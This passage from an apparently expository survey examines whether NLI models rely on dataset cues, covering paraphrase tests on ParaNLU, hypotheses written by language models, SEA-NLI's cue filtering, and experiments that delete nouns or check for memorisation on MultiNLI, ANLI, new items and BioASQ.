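The choice of items explains part of DeBERTa's drop. The items were sampled by RoBERTa's confidence, and the correction can't fully make up for that, as with the consistency scores. We can avoid the correction by comparing each model's accuracy on the 250 original items with its accuracy on their paraphrases. DeBERTa's accuracy then drops by 6.4 points instead of 10.7 on the SNLI-based items, and by 6.5 instead of 15.5 on social norms. The BiLSTM's accuracy now drops more than DeBERTa's on social norms, by 8.0 points.

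RoBERTa's accuracy rises by 1 to 5 points on each of the four datasets in this comparison, again because the sample deliberately included many items that RoBERTa had got wrong. Some of those errors depended on the exact wording, so the model could answer correctly once the item was paraphrased. The uncorrected comparison therefore makes RoBERTa look better than it is, and the corrected one probably makes DeBERTa look worse than it is.

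One would expect the better model to stay ahead on an ordinary sample. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased the questions in several language-model benchmarks and found that the models' accuracy changed but their ranking mostly did not. On ParaNLU, by contrast, DeBERTa beats RoBERTa on all four test sets but falls behind it on three of the four sets of paraphrases.

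Models with quite different accuracy can lose about the same amount of it when questions are reworded. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two language models with about 7 billion parameters each, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on school science questions from the ARC benchmark. Qwen2.5 got 89 percent of the harder questions right in their original wording, and Mistral got 75 percent. Both lost between 6 and 10 percentage points when the questions were reworded, and both got some questions right only after rewording.

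### Changed labels and unfamiliar wording

A paraphrase that accidentally changes the correct label costs a good model more than a poor one. Suppose a model with accuracy a always gives the same answer to every wording of an item, and a fraction m of the paraphrases have the opposite label from the one on record. The model is marked wrong on those it would otherwise have got right, and right on those it would have got wrong. With two labels, its accuracy drops by

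m × (2a − 1)

If 5 percent of the labels change, a model that is 91 percent accurate loses 4.1 percentage points of accuracy, one that is 68 percent accurate loses 1.8, and one that guesses at random loses none.

The formula also limits how much of the models' drops on ParaNLU changed labels can explain. Labels would have to change in about 13 percent of the SNLI-based paraphrases to account for DeBERTa's whole drop, but in only about 3 percent to account for RoBERTa's. Both models answered the same paraphrases, so changed labels can hardly be the main reason for DeBERTa's larger drop.

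A related problem is that some labels were doubtful before any paraphrasing. When Rudinger and colleagues asked new workers to judge the original ATOMIC updates, the workers recognised only 69 percent of the weakeners, judged 11 percent to be strengtheners, and couldn't agree on another 18 percent. If an update is that ambiguous, a slightly milder or stronger paraphrase could change which answer is reasonable, and the checker, who already knew the intended label, might not notice.

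Unfamiliar wording can also lower accuracy when the labels are right and the partial-input cues are intact. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, show this with back-translation, which rewords a sentence by translating it into another language and back. They trained RoBERTa on a version of MultiNLI's training set back-translated through Finnish. For testing, they took XNLI, a set of English NLI items that professionals had translated into 14 other languages, and machine-translated those versions back into English.

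A RoBERTa model trained on the original MultiNLI averaged 77.7 percent on this test, and one trained on reworded text averaged 82.3 percent. The two models were almost equal on the original English items (91.2 and 91.4 percent). To check that the benefit was limited to translated text, Artetxe and colleagues collected 2,490 new pairs written in Spanish. Training on reworded text raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 78.7 to 80.5 percent on professional English translations of these pairs. It made no clear difference for a multilingual model tested on the original Spanish. So part of the accuracy a model loses on reworded text comes from a mismatch with its training data, and training on similar text can recover that part.

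Artetxe and colleagues trace much of the mismatch to word overlap. The translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately, so a word that appeared in both could be translated two different ways. Back-translating the training data has a similar effect and makes overlap a less reliable cue. Training on the back-translated data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.9 to 80.6 percent on a test that uses word overlap to mislead models, but lowered it from 72.9 to 56.6 percent on a test of antonyms.

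The paraphrases in ParaNLU reword the update but leave the premise and hypothesis unchanged, so the update may share fewer words with them. That loss of overlap could change a full-input model's answer, but it can't affect a model that is given only the update.

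## Hypotheses written by language models

The cues in SNLI and MultiNLI could come from the crowd workers, who may have been in a hurry, or from the task. Anyone who has to write a true, a possible and a false sentence about the same caption might use similar tricks. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues conjectured that the framing of the task strongly affected what the workers wrote. Giving the same task to a different kind of writer is one way to test this.

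### SNLI's instructions as a prompt

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to the language models GPT-4, Llama-2 70b, Mistral 7b and PaLM 2. The prompt kept the original examples about two dogs running through a field and changed little except the answer format. Each model wrote three hypotheses per caption, for a total of 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs. The human-written comparison was a part of SNLI.

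Proebsting and Poliak then checked the labels of 300 pairs from each source. They agreed with 94.3 percent of GPT-4's labels, 92.7 percent of SNLI's, 89.7 percent of Llama's and 83.7 percent of Mistral's. They agreed with 77.0 percent of PaLM 2's labels and dropped that model. The models were worst at entailment, where Mistral's labels were right only 70 percent of the time.

They trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each of the four remaining datasets, a Naive Bayes classifier that used single words and a fine-tuned BERT, and tested every classifier on all four evaluation sets. An earlier version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, lists the accuracies. The first number in each cell is for Naive Bayes and the second for BERT, in percent:

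| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 64 / 72 | 67 / 70 | 64 / 65 | 82 / 88 |
| Llama | 49 / 58 | 85 / 91 | 70 / 70 | 77 / 81 |
| Mistral | 45 / 51 | 61 / 77 | 80 / 86 | 64 / 72 |
| GPT-4 | 51 / 65 | 69 / 73 | 69 / 68 | 92 / 96 |

BERT, trained and tested on hypotheses from the same source, scored 72 percent on those written by humans and 86 to 96 percent on those written by models. The label is therefore even easier to predict from the models' hypotheses than from the crowd workers'. GPT-4's hypotheses were the easiest to classify, although its labels were the most accurate, so careless work is an unlikely explanation.

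### The models' give-away words

The models use many of the same strategies as SNLI's human writers. The models' entailed hypotheses use general words like "person" and "activity", their neutral ones add intentions or relationships ("trying", "friends"), and their contradictions include negations. Models and human writers also sometimes contradict a caption by changing the sex of the people in it.

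The models repeat themselves far more than the workers did, however. The last column of this table is calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that a word occurs at most once per hypothesis:

| Writer | Word | Label | Share of the word's occurrences with that label | Share of that label's hypotheses containing the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | sleeping | Contradiction | 84% | 3% |
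| GPT-4 | swimming | Contradiction | 92% | 34% |
| Llama | person | Entailment | 81% | 40% |
| Mistral | There | Entailment | 99% | 37% |
| Mistral | The | Contradiction | 81% | 70% |

"Sleeping" is the most common word that gives away the label in SNLI. "Swimming" also gives away the label in GPT-4's hypotheses, which contain the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. A Naive Bayes classifier that used only the ten most informative words scored above 60 percent on each of the model-written datasets, but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI.

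Part of this repetition comes from how the datasets were written. SNLI's instructions advised workers not to reuse the same sentence. The models responded to each caption separately, so GPT-4 had no record of how often its earlier hypotheses had placed someone in a pool. SNLI also had many writers, while each of the other datasets had one.

The models may also have copied from the prompt. "The", "sitting" and "couch" are all among Mistral's give-away words for contradiction, and all three appear in the prompt's example contradiction, which is about pets on a couch. Similarly, "There" and "outdoors" appear in the example entailment. Changing the examples would be an easy test. If they are responsible, putting the pets in a car should make "couch" less common. Proebsting and Poliak used a single prompt and left such variations to later work.

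### Whose habits the models share

Nearly every classifier trained on one language model's hypotheses does better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI. For example, the BERT classifier trained on Mistral's hypotheses scores 77 percent on Llama's and 72 percent on GPT-4's, but only 51 percent on SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the language models may have similar biases.

This is only partly convincing, because SNLI is hard for every classifier, and even the BERT classifier trained on it gets only 72 percent. We can allow for this by expressing each classifier's lead over chance as a percentage of the lead of the classifier trained on the same source as the test set. By this measure, which isn't in the paper, the GPT-4 classifier gets 82 percent on SNLI, 69 percent on Llama's hypotheses and 66 percent on Mistral's. GPT-4's cues therefore seem closer to the crowd workers' than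 to the other models'. The Mistral classifier shows the opposite pattern, with 46 percent on SNLI, 76 percent on Llama's hypotheses and 62 percent on GPT-4's. The Llama classifier is in between.

The first row of the accuracy table supports this reading. A BERT trained only on human hypotheses correctly labels 88 percent of GPT-4's hypotheses. This is higher than its accuracy on SNLI itself and higher than the accuracy of the BERTs trained on Llama's or Mistral's hypotheses. GPT-4 apparently uses many of the same strategies as the workers, but more consistently.

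Language models also differ in how they write. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a response, and it was right 97.1 percent of the time. Those responses are much longer than an NLI hypothesis, but the result makes it unlikely that models share one "machine style".

So the cues don't depend on crowd workers, and the task is probably responsible for many of them. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, though, because the models learned to write from human text, which may have included SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak wanted to check for this by using models with public training data, but those models didn't write accurate entailments. The hypotheses from the models they did use shared few words with SNLI's for the same caption and label, which rules out wholesale copying.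 A model could still have learned from SNLI what kind of sentence usually goes with each label.

### SEA-NLI's attempt to remove the cues

If a model's first drafts contain cues, dataset builders can forbid those cues and filter out any that remain. *SEA-NLI*, which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, did both. In one item, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, which contradicts "Dan bought a bedding item" because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

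GPT-5.2 wrote the premises and hypotheses from Wikipedia topics. A pilot set of 2,400 pairs had the usual problem of frequent words tied to labels. Neutral hypotheses, for instance, tended to contain "might", "may" or "likely". (Mistral had the same habit on SNLI's captions, where 98 percent of its hypotheses with "may" were neutral.) The builders banned the words they had found and added further rules to the prompt:

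- The hypotheses for one premise may differ in length by at most four words.
- A contradiction may not simply negate the premise.
- An entailment may not reuse too many of the premise's words or just replace a noun with a more general one.
- Neutral and contradictory hypotheses may not contain words like "all", "always" or "only".

They also had GPT-5.2 rewrite any premise that explained the cultural concept, since the explanation would make the knowledge unnecessary.

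The builders then tested the items on two classifiers, a logistic regression on the words of the English version and a DeBERTa-v3 model already trained for NLI. If either predicted an item's label correctly, GPT-5.2 rewrote the item under stricter instructions, and the builders tested the new version on both classifiers. Only 492 of the first 23,712 items (2.07 percent) were mislabeled by both. Three more rounds added 1.23, 1.28 and 0.82 percent, and the builders stopped there. Native speakers then reviewed the dataset and changed 8.89 percent of the labels.

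The finished dataset has 1,443 "normal" items from the first round and 717 "hard" items from the later rounds. The normal set has three hypotheses for each premise and is about three times as large as the number of items that passed the first round, so it seems that all three hypotheses for a premise were included if one of them passed. If so, most of the normal items did not pass the filter themselves.

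### What the filter left behind

The builders scored two simple rules by F1, which combines the share of a label's items that a rule finds with how often the rule is right when it gives that label. Random guessing on three balanced labels would score about 33 percent.

| Rule | Unfiltered | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most word overlap means entailment, least means neutral | 57.0% | 54.1% | 39.7% |
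| Longest hypothesis means entailment, shortest means neutral | 51.0% | 39.0% | 54.0% |

After filtering, the overlap cue is almost as strong as before in the normal set, and the length cue is slightly stronger in the hard set. The builders attribute the length result to the large share of entailments in the hard set, and they may be right. But their statement that they found no patterns a model could exploit is too strong.

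*SEA-NLI* also reports a hypothesis-only test, in which two Gemma models with 27 billion parameters scored between 21 and 29 percent. It presents these scores, all below chance, as evidence that the dataset is robust. But the Gemma models were not trained on the dataset's hypotheses, so they could not learn its cues. Without a premise, a sensible reader would label almost everything neutral, and always answering neutral gives an F1 of about 17 percent on balanced labels. The low scores may mean only that the Gemma models leaned towards that answer. The usual test, which trains a model on the hypotheses, would be more informative.

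More generally, a dataset filtered against particular classifiers may still contain cues that another classifier can use. BERT used such cues in SWAG, as described earlier. In SEA-NLI, the hard set was hardest for small fine-tuned models, the same general type as the DeBERTa filter. On the English versions, three of them scored 18 to 26 points lower on the hard set than on the normal set, compared with about 12 points for GPT-5.4 and 9 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the difficulty may therefore be specific to models like the filter.

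The filter can also reverse a cue. Suppose the logistic regression has learned that "hot" usually means contradiction. Items with "hot" then pass only if they have a different label, so among the remaining items "hot" is evidence against contradiction. DeBERTa's predictions can be used the same way. If DeBERTa is wrong about every item that passed, ruling out its answer leaves two labels, and guessing between them will be right half the time. The corrected labels weaken this effect a little, since DeBERTa may have been right about some of the items that were relabeled.

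Building the balance into the dataset gives a stronger guarantee. Editing only the premises, as Román Jaimes did, can make each hypothesis appear equally often under every label, so that no hypothesis-only classifier can do better than chance. The premises could still contain cues, because the model now writes them to fit a given label.

### Whether machine paraphrases add cues

Many paraphrase tests also use paraphrases written by language models. If model-written text has its own patterns, paraphrasing may remove one cue and add another. This is an inference, as no study seems to have measured it for NLI.

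A rewriting model can strengthen a cue to the label without being given the label. Crowd workers might express the purpose in a neutral hypothesis with "to", "for", "because" or "so that", each of which is a weak cue. If a model rewrites most of these as "in order to", it merges several weak cues into one strong one. A habit that affects all labels equally, such as starting every sentence with "The", would not be a cue.

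Research on other kinds of text makes the idea plausible. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, trained classifiers to predict authors' traits, such as age and political affiliation, and then had language models polish the texts. The classifiers' F1 scores fell by 5 to 9 points but stayed above chance. Some cues survived, but others disappeared, including the link between an author's gender and words for negative emotions. The polishing also skewed the predictions, and the classifiers more often mistook Republican authors for Democrats. Because the classifiers were trained only on the original texts, the experiment couldn't detect cues that existed only in the polished ones.

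A rewriting model's style can affect answers even without creating a cue. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* tested 11 models on claims about tables and figures. When a language model rewrote the claims in a more cautious tone, all 11 gave a higher probability that the evidence supported them, by 2 to 6 percentage points for supported claims and 2 to 9 points for refuted ones. Some of this increase is reasonable, because "approximately 46.6%" is easier to support than "46.6%". Accuracy mostly stayed about the same, and ordinary polishing had little effect.

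To find out whether paraphrasing adds cues to an NLI dataset, researchers could train a hypothesis-only model on the paraphrases and compare three results:

| Trained on | Tested on | What above-chance accuracy would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | Originals | Cues in the original wording |
| Originals | Paraphrases | Original cues that survived |
| Paraphrases | Paraphrases | Any cues in the paraphrases, old or new |

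Srikanth and colleagues' experiment on ParaNLU covers the first two rows for human paraphrases. If accuracy were much higher in the third row than in the second, the paraphrases would contain cues that a model trained on the originals hadn't learned. Some of these might be old cues in new words, so running the same test on human paraphrases of the same items would help. Higher accuracy in the third row than in the first would be clearer evidence, because it would mean the rewriting had made the labels easier to guess overall.

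Sun and colleagues used a similar design to test whether a classifier can tell which model wrote a text. They had another model paraphrase all the responses, trained a new classifier on the paraphrases, and still got 91.4 percent accuracy.

All paraphrases of an item would have to be on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the classifier could recognise the item. ParaNLU is probably too small to train on, but Hu and colleagues' rewritten version of MultiNLI would be large enough. The same check would suit test items that a language model writes from scratch.

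## Large language models on damaged and newly written items

Another way to look for cues is to damage test items until people struggle to answer them, then test models on them. In *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues deleted every noun from MultiNLI's evaluation items. One contradiction became "To be sure, not all are" followed by "Every single is a". BERT still labelled it correctly, and its accuracy over all the items fell only from 83.7 to 69.8 percent. *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar drop for RoBERTa, from 87.9 to 72.9 percent.

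Both papers interpret such scores as a sign of artifacts, but they aren't always one, because a damaged item can still support part of a real inference. For example, "not all" still conflicts with "every single" after the nouns are removed.

Large language models raise another possibility. Their training text comes from the web and may include the benchmark, so a model might recognise a damaged item and remember its label. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models and several smaller fine-tuned ones to find out whether memory or cues explain the high scores. The two explanations predict different results:

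| Test | If models remember items | If models use surviving cues |
|---|---|---|
| Compare items found in the training text with the rest | Found items survive damage better | No difference |
| Compare items solvable from the hypothesis alone with the rest | No difference | Solvable items survive better |
| Remove the words that carry the cues | No special effect | Solvable items lose their advantage |
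| Write new items in MultiNLI's style | New items survive badly | New items survive about as well as old ones |

### Measuring what a model keeps

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare models with different starting scores using the retained share, R, the same measure used for paraphrases in the discussion of ParaNLU. In their own runs, RoBERTa scored 87.8 percent on intact MultiNLI items and 72.8 percent with the nouns removed. With chance at 33.3 percent, R is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72 percent.

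Language models' accuracy can be misleading because they often favour one answer regardless of the input. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review as examples, then "N/A", which has no sentiment, in place of a third review. The model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8 percent.

Damaged input makes models favour one answer more strongly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52 percent of the intact MultiNLI items and 87 percent of those without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this by recentring the scores. They subtract each answer's average score over all the items, then pick the highest result. Suppose a model's average probabilities are 70 percent for neutral, 20 for entailment and 10 for contradiction, and on one item it gives 60, 35 and 5. Neutral is still the most probable answer,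 but the recentred answer is entailment because only entailment is above its average. The study does the same with log-probabilities. DeepSeek's retained share on MultiNLI without nouns is 22 percent before recentring and 49 percent after it.

Answering "neutral" may be sensible when the nouns are missing. Recentred accuracy measures how much information about the label remains in a model's scores, which can be more than its answers show.

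### MultiNLI and ANLI without nouns

Every system that answers directly kept more of its above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI than on ANLI:

| System | MultiNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
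| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43% | 38% |

Model size made little difference to the share kept on MultiNLI. The two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, kept nearly the same share, although the larger one was about ten points more accurate on intact ANLI items.

ANLI is a natural comparison because its builders tried to keep out the usual cues. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected it in three rounds, each with these steps:

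1. A crowd worker saw a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label but might fool a model.
2. The model labelled the pair, and the worker saw its probabilities. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.
3. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement between them.
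4. The researchers added the new data to the training set and trained a stronger model for the next round.

In one item, the passage contrasts melee weapons, which are for hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment.

The test sets contain only items that fooled the model and passed the check, so a contradiction that the model could spot from a "not" would rarely have been included. A RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses scored between 29 and 33 percent on ANLI's three rounds, no better than guessing. But when the training data included ANLI's hypotheses, a hypothesis-only RoBERTa reached 49.7 percent on the first round and 42.8 percent on the third, which shows that ANLI has cues of its own.

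The contrast between the datasets is therefore real, but cues may not be the only reason for it. By the 2021 paper's counts, removing nouns deletes about 8 words from a MultiNLI item and between 23 and 28 from an ANLI item, where the premises are much longer. Many of these will be names that an item about a Wikipedia passage depends on. On ANLI, GPT-4o kept 37 percent of its above-chance accuracy when given only the intact hypothesis, but 26 percent when given both sentences without their nouns. On MultiNLI, it kept 26 percent with the hypothesis alone and 56 percent with both sentences without their nouns. So removing nouns seems to do more damage on ANLI, whatever cues the dataset contains.

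Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, is the exception. It kept nearly as much of its accuracy on damaged ANLI items as on damaged MultiNLI items, and it was more accurate on intact ANLI items (77.9 percent) than on intact MultiNLI items (71.8 percent). Reasoning may make a model less dependent on cues, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because the result comes from one model tested on the first 400 items of each task. With so few items, sampling error alone could move the MultiNLI figure by more than ten points.

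Grok also returns no answer scores, so its results could not be recentred. For the four open models, recentring reduced the accuracy lost without nouns by 2 to 6 points on MultiNLI, but by at most about 2 points on ANLI's first round. Grok's MultiNLI figure may therefore be too low, which would make the exception look larger than it is.

### Looking for the benchmark in the training data

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways. First, they hid one word of an item and had Qwen guess it. When the word could also occur in the other sentence of the pair, Qwen was right 43 to 70 percent of the time on most tasks, but much of this was copying. When the word occurred nowhere else in the item, it was right 29 percent of the time on MultiNLI and 27 to 34 percent on ANLI.

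They then measured how predictable each item's least likely words were to OLMo 3 32B. Text that a model has trained on should be more predictable to it. These words were unusually predictable in the first two rounds of ANLI, probably because the passages in those rounds come from Wikipedia.

The third check searched OLMo's training data, which its developers publish, for 13-word sequences from the two datasets. It found matches for 72 percent of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21 percent of MultiNLI's. Few of the long hypotheses in either dataset had matches (1 to 4 percent). If seeing a text in training helped a model handle missing nouns, the models should have done better on ANLI than on MultiNLI.

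Damaging an item didn't reduce accuracy any less when its premise was in the training data. Of 80 comparisons across four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage, seven showed a reliable difference, and chance alone would produce about four. The seven differences went in both directions.

MultiNLI's premises come from published texts, so a premise can appear in a model's training data without its hypothesis or label. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, suspect that this explains the overlaps they found. They trained two Llama-style models from scratch and compared scores on whole NLI test sets with scores on the items without overlapping text. For SNLI and MultiNLI, the overlap had almost no effect on scores.

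These searches also miss reworded copies, and comparing accuracy on seen and unseen items may miss the effect of training on similar items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by just as much on the other half. If the same holds for NLI benchmarks, training on part of MultiNLI could raise a model's accuracy as much on unseen items as on the ones it had seen.

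This may well have happened with OLMo. The search covered the first training stage of OLMo 2, the previous version. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), 5 percent of the text in a later stage came from Flan, a collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. The original Flan collection includes MultiNLI's training set. The OLMo models may therefore have learned MultiNLI's cues from its training items, much as RoBERTa did. That would be exposure to the benchmark, but not remembering the test answers.

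### Easy and hard items without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested for cues directly, using the same kind of easy/hard split as Gururangan and colleagues. Their hypothesis-only classifier, a logistic regression on words and word pairs, got 54.3 percent of the MultiNLI items right.

The three language models least affected by the damage to MultiNLI usually lost less accuracy on easy items than on hard ones. For OLMo 3 32B, the difference was 7.5 points when the nouns were removed, 10.2 when the words were shuffled and 18.1 when the premise was removed. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen showed the same pattern, though Qwen's difference without nouns was only 2 points.

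When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only nouns and verbs, the pattern reversed, and easy items lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than hard ones. This removed words like "not", "no" and "never", which are strong cues for contradiction in MultiNLI. They conclude that these words had made the easy items easier to solve.

Memorisation doesn't easily explain the reversal, since a model that recognised an item from its remaining words should not do worse on the easy items. But the reversal doesn't prove that the models used negation as a shortcut. Removing "not" from "The differential will not grow" also changes the sentence's meaning, so a model that compared the premise and hypothesis properly would get the same items wrong.

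The results for the other models are weaker. Muse Glimmer showed the easy-item advantage only when the verbs were missing or the words were shuffled. DeepSeek showed it only without the premise, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 didn't show it at all. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were missing, the opposite of what the cue explanation predicts, and showed no reliable difference under other kinds of damage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested these hosted models on at most 2,000 MultiNLI items, so they could have missed small effects, but that can't explain GPT-4o's larger loss on easy items. They acknowledge that these models may have memorised parts of MultiNLI or may use cues that the classifier doesn't detect, such as word overlap.

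### The 368 new items

To test models on items they couldn't have memorized in training, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia articles and news summaries written after 1 September 2026, and dropped any with a 13-word sequence found in OLMo's training data. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which weren't among the models tested, then wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise in two styles. For the MultiNLI style, they received MultiNLI's instructions and some of its training pairs. For the "cue-free" style, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

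Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels and matched them 85.6 percent of the time. The researchers dropped every item with a disagreement or a reported problem, which left 168 items in MultiNLI's style and 148 cue-free ones. The other 52 items pair a sentence from the first version of a new Wikipedia article with one from its current version.

The two styles differed in cues. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5 percent on the MultiNLI-style items, higher than on MultiNLI itself, which fits the evidence that language models exaggerate the crowd workers' habits. It scored 41.9 percent on the cue-free items, a little above chance. Negations appeared in 39 percent of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones.

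In this table, the first number in each cell is for MultiNLI-style items and the second for cue-free ones:

| Model | Accuracy, intact | R without nouns | R with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0% | 75 / 57% | 50 / 62% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 / 94.6% | 73 / 54% | 59 / 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3% | 72 / 47% | 49 / 71% |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6% | 60 / 51% | 56 / 69% |
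| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 / 98.0% | 54 / 45% | 50 / 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6% | 53 / 49% | 46 / 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 / 93.2% | 52 / 37% | 42 / 68% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 / 93.9% | 50 / 42% | – |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more on the MultiNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57 percent). They also kept about as much on the MultiNLI-style items as on MultiNLI itself, or more, which they couldn't have done by remembering test items. Some of the gaps between the MultiNLI-style and cue-free items are small, and DeepSeek's, at four points, is well within sampling error for sets of this size. The agreement among the models is more convincing, but they all answered the same items, so a few unusual ones could have affected every model.

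Among items in the MultiNLI style, easy ones lost 11 to 28 fewer points than hard ones when the nouns were missing, and the difference was reliable for every model except OLMo 3 32B. So the hosted models showed the effect on these items, although most of them hadn't on MultiNLI itself.

With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more of their accuracy on the cue-free items than on the MultiNLI-style items. As on MultiNLI, some of this reversal probably comes from lost meaning. If a third of the MultiNLI-style items are contradictions, about 22 of the 168 contain a negation. Getting all 22 wrong would lower accuracy by 13 points and R by about 20 points. The gaps between the two styles are 12 to 26 points, so the removal of negations could explain much of the reversal, whether or not the models had used negations as a shortcut.

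The models didn't need the cues, however. They were right on 93 to 98 percent of intact cue-free items, and the hypotheses alone contain far too little information for that accuracy, so the models must have compared them with the premises. Their scores of 98 to 100 percent on intact MultiNLI-style items don't show which method they used, because a model can guess from a negation, compare the sentences or do both and score about the same. The results on items without nouns suggest that the models can fall back on cues when they can no longer compare the sentences.

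The new items are easier than MultiNLI, partly because the researchers discarded any that caused disagreement. Most have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The style of the items was not new, so a model trained on MultiNLI could have learned which words go with which label and applied that knowledge to the new items.

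### Answers from prior knowledge

A model can also do well on damaged items because it already knows the answer, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis showed using BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Experts write questions that come up in their work and base the answers on relevant passages they select from published articles (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023, *BioASQ-QA*). One yes/no question is "Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites?"

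The passage serves as the premise and the question as the hypothesis. A classifier trained on the questions alone scored 64.5 percent on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9 percent from always giving the more common answer, so the questions contain no obvious cues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages, the language models still kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance, compared with 26 to 51 percent for MultiNLI without premises. These shares are based on AUC, which for a yes/no task is the probability that a model scores a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, and which a general preference for "yes" doesn't affect.

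Reducing the passages to their nouns and verbs also did little harm. The models kept 83 to 96 percent on BioASQ and 38 to 47 percent on MultiNLI. The most likely reason is their extensive knowledge of biology, which is world knowledge rather than a quirk of the dataset.

Prior knowledge can still make a test of inference invalid. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes an "attestation bias", in which a model accepts a hypothesis because its training text supports it, regardless of the premise. Newer models seem to do this mainly when the text doesn't contain the answer. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models short texts about ordinary people with celebrities' names. When a text stated the person's job, no model replaced it with the celebrity's. When a text didn't mention a job, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the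 celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for an invented name, despite instructions to use only the text. High scores on BioASQ without the passages are therefore poor evidence that a model ignores the passages when it has them.

### Removing words and rewording

Removing nouns destroys much of an item's meaning but leaves many cues in place, while paraphrasing keeps the meaning and may remove cues. A model that relied only on the word "not" would therefore do well without nouns and badly on paraphrases that avoided negation. A model that relied only on comparing meanings would show the opposite pattern.

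In practice, neither test fully separates the two. Some inferences can still be made without nouns, as with "not all" and "every single", and cues in the content can remain after paraphrase, as most of those in ParaNLU's updates probably did.

Srikanth and colleagues checked that each paraphrase kept its label, so a model that changes its answer has made a mistake on at least one version. Scores on damaged items are harder to interpret, because the original label may no longer be correct once the nouns are removed. For example, BERT got one MultiNLI entailment right when the hypothesis, without its nouns, read "The of saving". A careful reader would refuse to label that item, and the scoring would count the refusal as an error.

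Nobody seems to have tested models on the same items both with reworded hypotheses and with the nouns removed. The new MultiNLI-style items would suit this well, because the models can't have memorised them and nearly always solve them when they are intact. Models that compare the premise with the hypothesis should still answer correctly when a negated hypothesis is reworded without negation, for example when "did not grow" becomes "stayed the same size". Removing the nouns from both wordings would then show how much of the models' accuracy without nouns depends on the word "not".
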